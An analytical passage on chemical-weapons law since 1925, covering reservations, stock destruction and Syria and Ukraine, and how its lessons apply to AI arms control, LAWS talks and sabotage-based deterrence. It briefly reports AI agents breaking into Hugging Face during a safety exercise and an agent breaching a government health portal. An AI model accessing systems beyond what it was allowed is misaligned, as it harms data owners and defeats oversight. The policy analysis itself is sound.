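Under the 1993 treaty, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless a state holds it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and in amounts that fit that use. The treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules, which Zanders and colleagues explain. The first contains agents with few peaceful uses and carries the strictest controls. The second covers chemicals with more commercial value, and the third covers those that industry uses in large quantities. Governments declare their plants and the OPCW inspects them, with 913 inspections carried out by December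 2000.

The 1993 treaty also revived the trade ban that the Geneva conference abandoned in 1925, in a form that met the small states' complaint. Every party gives up its gas, and the trade restrictions apply to countries that have not joined. From April 2000, parties could no longer sell those countries chemicals on the treaty's second list, which gives countries outside the treaty a commercial reason to join.

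### Withdrawing the reservations

A reserved right to use gas contradicted a promise never to possess it. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War* (1972) records that Ireland's early withdrawal of its reservation took effect on 10 February 1972, two months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Most other states took much longer to withdraw theirs.

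Britain withdrew its reservation in two steps. On 27 September 1991 its ambassador gave up the right to retaliate with biological weapons, which left the chemical part in place, according to Hansard (1991). Britain withdrew the rest on 20 December 2002, according to the United Nations' *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2004). France withdrew its reservations in 1996, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *The fight against biological weapons*.

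Russia needed a law to cancel the Soviet reservations of 1928, and President Putin sent a bill to parliament on 22 May 2000. The statement reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Geneva Protocol Anniversary* (2000) presented this as a commitment to the ban on biological weapons in particular. Both houses approved the bill that autumn, and Russia notified France, the Protocol's depositary, on 15 January 2001.

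The table shows how many full years each government spent under the newer treaties before it gave up the matching right to retaliate.

| State | Biological part withdrawn | Chemical part withdrawn | Years under the 1972 treaty | Years under the 1993 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | September 1991 | December 2002 | 16 | 5 |
| France | 1996 | 1996 | 11 or 12 | None |
| Russia | January 2001 | January 2001 | 25 | 3 |
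| United States | Never reserved | Still in force | None | 29 so far |

These delays probably had more to do with low priority than with any wish to keep the option to retaliate. Britain had no chemical weapons in the 1990s. The Soviet Union did have a biological programme for most of its 25-year delay, but it was hiding the programme and had little need of a reservation to continue it.

South Korea withdrew part of its reservation in September 2002 and Portugal withdrew all of its own that December. Withdrawals then stopped. Armenia, Belarus, Iran, Russia and South Africa objected to this in a paper published as the OPCW's *The Geneva Protocol of 1925* (2013), arguing that keeping a right to retaliate with chemical weapons "runs contrary to the obligations" of the 1993 treaty. Armenia was not yet a party to the Protocol itself, which it joined only in 2018, according to AMPEID's *Protocol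 for the Prohibition of the Use in War*.

### Who still keeps one

NTI lists 23 states as still having reservations: Algeria, Angola, Bahrain, Bangladesh, Cambodia, China, Fiji, India, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Libya, Nigeria, North Korea, Papua New Guinea, Serbia, the Solomon Islands, South Korea, Syria, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam. The list is undated, and some entries are doubtful. ProCon shows no reservation for Thailand or the Solomon Islands, and Syria's concerns its refusal to recognise Israel, not retaliation. China is listed because its Communist government announced in 1952 that it would keep to the Protocol as long as the other parties did.

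All but two of the 23 states belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. For those 21, the reservation has little legal effect, because being released from the Protocol does not release them from the Convention. The reservation would matter again if one of them withdrew from the Convention. Customary law might still bind that state, as Zanders says most governments and scholars now believe, but the state could cite its reservation to argue otherwise.

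The other two are Israel, which has signed the Convention without ratifying it, and North Korea, which has done neither. Israel's release clause is wider than any from the 1920s. It covers gas used by irregular forces and by groups or individuals operating from an enemy's territory. When Kuwait and Libya joined the Protocol with declarations that Israel considered invalid, Israel replied, in a note printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, that the principles of its own reservation would guide its conduct towards the two states.

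Every two years the UN General Assembly asks the states that still have reservations to withdraw them. The latest such resolution, *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, passed on 2 December 2024 by 181 votes to none, with two abstentions. Israel and the United States were the only states to abstain when the Assembly's disarmament committee voted a month earlier. The American abstention is hard to explain on military grounds, because the United States had by then destroyed its chemical weapons and could not lawfully replace them.

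These resolutions have changed very little. In *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2016), a note of a few lines, the UN Secretary-General reported that no state had withdrawn a reservation since the previous resolution. His next report is due at the session that opened in September 2026, where the resolution should also come up for another vote.

### Destroying the stocks

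The 1993 treaty gave the possessors ten years from 1997 to destroy their weapons, with 1 per cent due by April 2000. Russia missed that first deadline. By December 2000 the four declared possessors had destroyed 5,352 tonnes, about 8 per cent of the total. In the United States the main obstacle was local opposition to burning nerve agent near people's homes, and Congress made the Pentagon study other methods. In May 2000 an operator's mistake at an incinerator in Utah released 18 milligrams of sarin. The plant did not resume full operation until the middle of September.

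Zanders and colleagues also list old factories that the parties allowed owners to convert to peaceful use. One was the plant at Randle in Cheshire, which Churchill had wanted working at full capacity in 1940.

Russia finished destroying its stocks in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. The OPCW had then verified the destruction of all declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes including those of Syria, Libya and other later members. Destroying the munitions that Japan abandoned in China is a separate task. The inspectors now spend much of their time on industry, and the OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* describes regular visits to military and industrial sites around the world.

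Declarations to the OPCW may not account for all chemical weapons. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside the treaty and have declared nothing, and members can leave weapons out of their declarations.

### Syria and Ukraine

Syria had been a party to the Protocol since 1968 and had built up a stock of nerve agent and mustard, largely in response to Israel's nuclear weapons. Its government used gas on its own population instead. On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus, and killed several hundred people, or more than 1,400 by the American count.

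The Protocol was poorly suited to the Syrian civil war because, as NTI notes, it implicitly excludes civil wars. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in autumn 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and handed them over for destruction. No state had threatened to retaliate with chemical weapons.

Syria had not given up all its chemical weapons. International investigators attributed a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and a chlorine attack on Douma a year later, to the Syrian air force. The government denied both. Chlorine is a particular problem for a possession ban because countries need it to treat drinking water, so inspectors cannot ask for its destruction. It becomes a chemical weapon only when somebody decides to put it in a bomb. In November 2017, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW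 investigation.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government has let the OPCW look for what he kept. In March 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that at least two of the places inspectors had visited might need to be declared, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). By then, fighting in the region had put further visits on hold.

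Chemical weapons have also been used away from the battlefield. In 2017 assassins killed the North Korean leader's half-brother with VX at an airport in Malaysia, and in 2018 a Russian nerve agent poisoned a former spy in Salisbury, England. The United Nations' *First Committee Sends Six Texts on Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports a 2024 draft resolution condemning the use of chemical weapons since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain. It passed by 155 votes to 9, with 16 abstentions, and China, Iran, Russia and Syria were among the opponents. At the same meeting, no state had voted against the resolution on the Geneva Protocol, which named no offender.

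The accusations in Ukraine mostly concern tear gas. Governments had disagreed about its use in war since 1930, and the Convention bans it as a method of warfare but allows it for policing. Ukraine reports thousands of cases in which Russian drones dropped gas grenades on its trenches, usually to drive soldiers into the open, where shells and bullets could reach them. Japan had used sneezing gas in China for the same purpose.

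In 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. OPCW laboratories found CS in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front, but the organisation's task did not include identifying who had used it. Russia denies the charges and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons.

Ukraine is a party to the Convention, so it could not lawfully retaliate with chemical weapons, and its allies have destroyed the stocks they might once have threatened to use on its behalf. These allies have sent masks and detectors, and Britain and the United States have imposed sanctions on the Russian units and institutes they hold responsible.

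## AI bans that forbid a use and leave the capability

Most of the rules governments have discussed for military AI resemble the Geneva Protocol more than the Chemical Weapons Convention. They forbid a particular use, or require human control over it, and leave each country free to develop and keep the system. Some domestic laws also forbid uses of AI, but a regulator enforces them, so they do not rely on a right to retaliate.

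### Rules between states

The shortest of these rules concerns nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Neither country gave up any weapon or AI system, and both can still use AI to detect missiles or suggest targets. The statement provides for no inspection or penalty. It resembles the understanding that Washington and Tokyo reached through neutral intermediaries in 1944, which was also not a treaty, but which both governments kept.

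Diplomats have spent more than ten years discussing a harder subject, lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, defines them as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

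The draft would prohibit the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Under one paragraph, states also "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from the few they need for training and countermeasures. This limit on possession probably covers very little, because almost any weapon has some lawful use. An autonomous drone may be unlawful in a city but lawful when it attacks tanks in an empty desert.

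The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a stricter rule that would forbid states to "develop and use" autonomous weapons that a person's presence or approach sets off. It also proposed restoring a limit dropped from the draft, under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day is a military target only for that day, and an autonomous weapon might strike it after it has gone back to civilian use.

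The experts adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The American Legion had made a similar argument in 1926 when it called gas humane. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the text's references to human control created no new legal standard.

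At the review conference that November, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Løvold (2026), writing for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

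The delegates gave themselves two years to draft an instrument, and the experts may recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations.

The 1925 conference also nearly ended with only a promise of more talks, until Burton proposed using the wording of the 1922 Washington treaty. In 2026 Russia would not accept even a mandate that mentioned limits on autonomous weapons. One likely reason is that the leading military powers expect to need these weapons, whereas few armies in 1925 were counting on gas.

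Private groups have proposed a wider set of rules. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments for an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Among the examples its organisers give, a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI is a use ban, while a ban on developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them is closer to a possession ban.

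The newest arrangement between the United States and China forbids nothing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments would start talks by November. China's foreign ministry described them as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". This is an aspiration, and it would be hard to detect either side breaking it.

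### Rules that a regulator enforces

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Most of its bans cover "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system for a listed purpose, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or recognising emotions at work and in schools. A company therefore may not sell such a system, but the Act does not apply to most research and testing before a product reaches the market. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions and covers only use, so a police force may own the equipment.

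An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review. The bans apply from 2 December 2026.

Enforcement in this system depends on whether the regulator can find a breach and is willing to act on it, not on reciprocity. A company cannot defend a banned product by pointing out that a competitor sold one first, and it risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. That threat is credible even if the victims have no equivalent system of their own.

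Enforcement is less certain when the state is the user. Each EU member decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined. The EU AI Act also does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the two autonomous drones in the desert and the city.

Domestic law can still support rules between states. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that Washington and Beijing would have to make their companies report serious incidents before warning each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention works similarly, since governments can declare only the chemical plants they know about.

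### The five conditions applied to two military uses

The Second World War cases suggested five conditions under which states refrain from using a weapon they have. Applying these conditions to autonomous weapons and AI-run cyber attacks extrapolates from a few old cases, and no war has tested it. Here, an AI-run cyber attack is one where software finds a weakness, breaks in and does damage with little human direction.

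The threat of retaliation in kind fitted the gas cases best, but it would do little to deter the use of autonomous weapons. Many armies have armed drones and could respond with autonomous weapons of their own. But a soldier is no worse off being killed by an autonomous drone than by a piloted one, and an army that already faces large numbers of piloted drones has little extra to fear. Gas threatened a new kind of suffering, for cities as well as armies. It may also be too late for deterrence, which did little in the trenches once both sides had begun using gas. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports activists' claims that armed drones able to strike targets independently are already present in some conflict zones, though not yet in widespread use.

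Several governments could answer a cyber attack on their electricity grid with one on the enemy's, but it is hard to make that threat believable beforehand. Churchill could boast of an immense store of gas bombs without making them less useful, but a state that reveals how it would enter an enemy's network helps the enemy to shut it out. A country that depends more heavily on computers also has more to lose in an exchange. Governments can threaten other kinds of reply. NATO has held since 2014 that a cyber attack could lead to collective defence, which is extended deterrence rather than retaliation in kind.

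Attribution is a serious problem for both uses. A doctor could recognise mustard burns, but the wreckage of a drone may show who built it without necessarily showing whether a person chose the target, and the attacker holds the records that could settle the matter. The ICRC wants any agreement to keep a requirement that autonomous weapons be traceable and explainable, which would help an army investigate its own mistakes. But the GGE on LAWS draft provides only for internal investigations, so the victim might never see the evidence.

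After a cyber attack, investigators have to work out who was responsible and whether AI ran it, and a power cut looks the same either way. Britain and the United States took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, a destructive program released in Ukraine in June 2017, and the only dispute there was over who was responsible. The US–China channel might help. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by VOA, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and a prompt admission could stop a government from mistaking one for the other. The channel would help less in a crisis, when a deliberate attacker could claim that it was an accident.

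The third condition is that few people can decide to use the weapon. The nuclear statement of 2024 largely meets this condition, since few states have nuclear weapons and in each of them very few people can order a launch. Rules on human control are meant to create the same condition for autonomous weapons. The UN draft calls for a responsible chain of command and for limits on how long a system operates, the area it covers and the number of targets it attacks. Tokyo's recall of gas munitions in 1944 had the same purpose. But drones are cheap and many states make them, and the ICRC warns that armed groups may acquire or modify autonomous weapons.

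A ban on use alone works less well against cyber attacks, because companies and criminal gangs can carry them out as well as governments. Software can also begin an attack that no government has ordered. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

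The two uses differ on the fourth condition, the availability of substitutes. An army can often use a remotely piloted drone instead of an autonomous one, until the enemy jams the radio link. Russian and Ukrainian crews have got round jamming by flying drones on long fibre-optic cables, but a cable limits the range and can break. The substitute is therefore weakest in heavy fighting, when an army most wants the drone to get through. A ban that is easy to accept in peacetime could put an army at a serious disadvantage in the first week of a war.

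A state has plenty of ways to cut off an enemy's electricity without AI. Human hackers did it in Ukraine in December 2015, when about 225,000 customers lost power, and missiles do it more thoroughly. A state with a strong military would therefore lose rather little by giving up AI for this purpose, and the ban would not do much for civilians facing blackouts unless it covered the other methods too. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilian objects by any method.

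Autonomous weapons differ most from gas in the last condition, dependence. Few officers had built their plans around gas, whereas Ukraine made unmanned systems a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024. The branch does not depend on full autonomy, but its commanders have good reason to resist limits on how drones develop. Legro's comparison suggests that autonomous weapons resemble the submarine and the bomber in this respect. Cyber forces need to break into networks for spying, but it is less clear that they depend on attacking civilian infrastructure.

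The nuclear statement looks fairly strong on this test, and a ban on using autonomous weapons looks weak. A ban on AI-run attacks on infrastructure looks stronger on substitutes and dependence than the weapons ban, but it could fail because of problems with attribution.

Supporters of a use ban can reasonably reply that, if Price and Tannenwald are right that legal opposition between the wars kept gas from becoming standard equipment, a rule on autonomous weapons might similarly slow the growth of dependence on them. The rule would have to come soon, because armies are still finding new uses for drones, whereas gas had been a disappointment for seven years when the delegates met in 1925.

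### A British reservation for AI

Suppose that governments adopted a one-sentence ban: "The parties shall not use artificial intelligence to attack civilian infrastructure." Modelled on the British reservation of 1930, a reservation to it might read:

1. The ban binds the United Kingdom only towards states that have also ratified it.
2. The ban ceases to bind the United Kingdom towards any enemy whose armed forces, or whose allies' armed forces, use artificial intelligence to attack civilian infrastructure.

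The first clause would be as harmless as the original only if Britain could attack one country without affecting others. The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to shipping and drug companies around the world and did billions of dollars in damage. A British attack on a state outside the treaty might be lawful under the clause and still shut down a port in a state that had ratified the treaty.

The words "armed forces" cause more trouble. In 1930 anybody firing gas shells was almost certainly a soldier, but intelligence agencies, contractors and criminals whom a government tolerates all carry out cyber attacks. Drafters could add "persons acting on the state's instructions", a standard from the law on state responsibility, but then Britain would have to prove the instructions. If a company's software agent breaks into a hospital's systems during a test, nobody has ordered the attack. A clause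 that left out such cases would let a government disguise an attack as a test, but one that covered them could release Britain from the treaty because of a company's mistake.

"Using AI" is also hard to define. If any help from AI counts, nearly every cyber attack will soon qualify, because attackers use AI to write their programs. If the clause covers only attacks without human direction, an attacker can avoid it by having a person approve the last step. The tear gas dispute raised the same problem, but governments agreed on what the substance was.

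In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had gained and kept access to the networks of American energy, water and transport operators, apparently to be able to disrupt those services in a crisis. China denies it. Gas was stored away from its targets, so a shell in a depot in Cheshire harmed nobody in Berlin. Hidden access to a network, by contrast, is a weapon stored inside the enemy's own equipment. Such access would probably not be "use" under the clause, so each side could plant it throughout the other's networks without breaking the ban.

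The ally clause fails for a different reason. In the original, one ally's breach ended the other side's obligation to the whole coalition, which SIPRI found hard to defend. In an AI ban, an attack by a contractor working for NATO's smallest member could end an enemy's obligation to the other 31. A third country, or a group that wanted the ban to collapse, could also forge evidence of a breach. In 1939 the danger was a breach by a panicky general, whose identity would have been known. Ending the obligation only towards the state responsible would remove most of this danger, but it would also remove the protection that the clause gave weak allies.

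The word "enemy" limits the clause to war, but governments carry out most cyber attacks in peacetime. If the drafters removed the word, small intrusions would keep releasing states from the ban, and it would soon bind almost none of them.

Even if all this drafting succeeded, a reply in kind to an attack on civilian infrastructure would fall on civilians, whereas Britain's reply to German gas at Loos in 1915 was an attack on soldiers. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on civilian objects and reprisals against them. When Britain ratified that treaty in 1998, it kept an exception that allows otherwise forbidden measures against an enemy that makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, but only to make the enemy stop, and only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. A British lawyer drafting a reservation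 today would probably start from the text of that exception, which follows the law of reprisal, rather than from the 1930 release clause, under which the whole obligation lapsed.

### Banning the use or banning the capability

Many writers on arms control think states can agree only on limits to particular uses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, draw on the history of earlier weapons bans, including those on gas. They argue that whether states want a limit depends on how useful the weapon is and how horrible or dangerous it seems. For the limit to work, the rule has to be clear, others have to be able to detect breaches, and the number of countries that must cooperate should be small.

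Scharre and Lamberth doubt that a general ban on military AI could work, because AI has many civilian uses and inspectors cannot easily tell what software will do. Viviani's objection of 1920 applies more strongly to AI, because a country with data centres has most of what it needs for military AI and can change a system's purpose with new instructions or further training.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a rule against use can be strong because "no gas" is simple and unambiguous, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. This argument supports the nuclear statement more than the other AI rules. "No machine launches a nuclear weapon" is similarly clear, though outsiders cannot see whether a state keeps to it. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", the phrase in the UN draft, raises the same kind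 of questions as "some gas".

Critics answer that a capability does harm even while nobody breaks the rule. Stocks can leak, as at Bari, where gas held only for retaliation injured hundreds of people. Leaders are also tempted to use them in an emergency, as in 1940, when Britain planned to use gas against a German landing on its beaches. Weapons also spread to new users. The ICRC argues for a ban on developing anti-personnel autonomous weapons partly because states and armed groups have acquired, modified and misused other weapons. It adds that police forces might adopt autonomous ones.

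Leaks and proliferation are probably a worse problem with AI than with chemical weapons. A stolen gas shell can be fired only once, but someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can use them repeatedly, and the owner may not notice the theft. A ban on use does not require governments to guard against this, although they have their own reasons to do so.

The weak point in the critics' argument is the difficulty of identifying an object to ban. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention had the same problem with chlorine, so they defined a weapon by its purpose and the quantity held. Copies of software cost almost nothing, so a quantity test would be of little use for AI. A purpose test is more promising where the purpose shapes the design. A mine-like device that fires at any person who comes near is a specialised product, and a state could ban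 its manufacture without banning the chips or software inside it. The ICRC's proposal is therefore closer to a workable possession ban than a general ban on military AI would be.

A ban on possession would still need willing governments. After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this and obtained treaties banning possession in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Devereaux would expect the same for any weapon that strong armies find useful. Supporters can point out that a treaty without the great powers still reduces the number of producers and gives campaigners a standard to cite, but it does not stop those powers from using the weapon against one another.

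### Sabotage in place of retaliation

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a different kind of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI. They warn that one state might gain a decisive advantage by being first to build AI far more capable than people. If a state made an aggressive bid for such dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with spying and covert cyber attacks on the model's training, and could go as far as bombing data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

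Retaliation in kind punishes the use of a weapon, whereas sabotaging a dangerous AI project would punish the building of a capability, so it works like a possession ban without a treaty. Britain did not need to know how much tabun Germany was making at Dyhernfurth to threaten retaliation for a gas attack. A government planning sabotage has to find the AI project in time, judge how far it has got, and distinguish it from the ordinary commercial training that goes on in the same buildings.

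If Hitler believed Ambros's warning that the Allies could copy tabun, his mistake made him more cautious, whereas a mistaken belief that a rival is about to build a decisive AI system would be a reason to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests ways to reduce this risk, including a clear ladder of escalation, data centres far from cities and more openness about what happens inside them. That openness is close to the inspection that makes a possession ban possible, and governments that could agree on it might not need sabotage.

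The proposal does address a case that retaliation in kind cannot. A threat to retaliate deters only if the victim can still retaliate after the first attack. Gas was never likely to disarm a major power in one blow. Nobody knows whether an AI system will be able to disable an opponent's forces or networks on the first day, but if one could, the opponent would have nothing to retaliate with, and a no-first-use pact would protect it only as long as the other side kept its word.

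Sabotage also conflicts with the kind of use ban that states might agree on. Commercial data centres and the power stations that supply them are civilian infrastructure, at least until an army relies on them. A covert attack on a rival's training run, using the best tools available, would probably be an AI-run cyber attack on the targets that such a ban is meant to protect.
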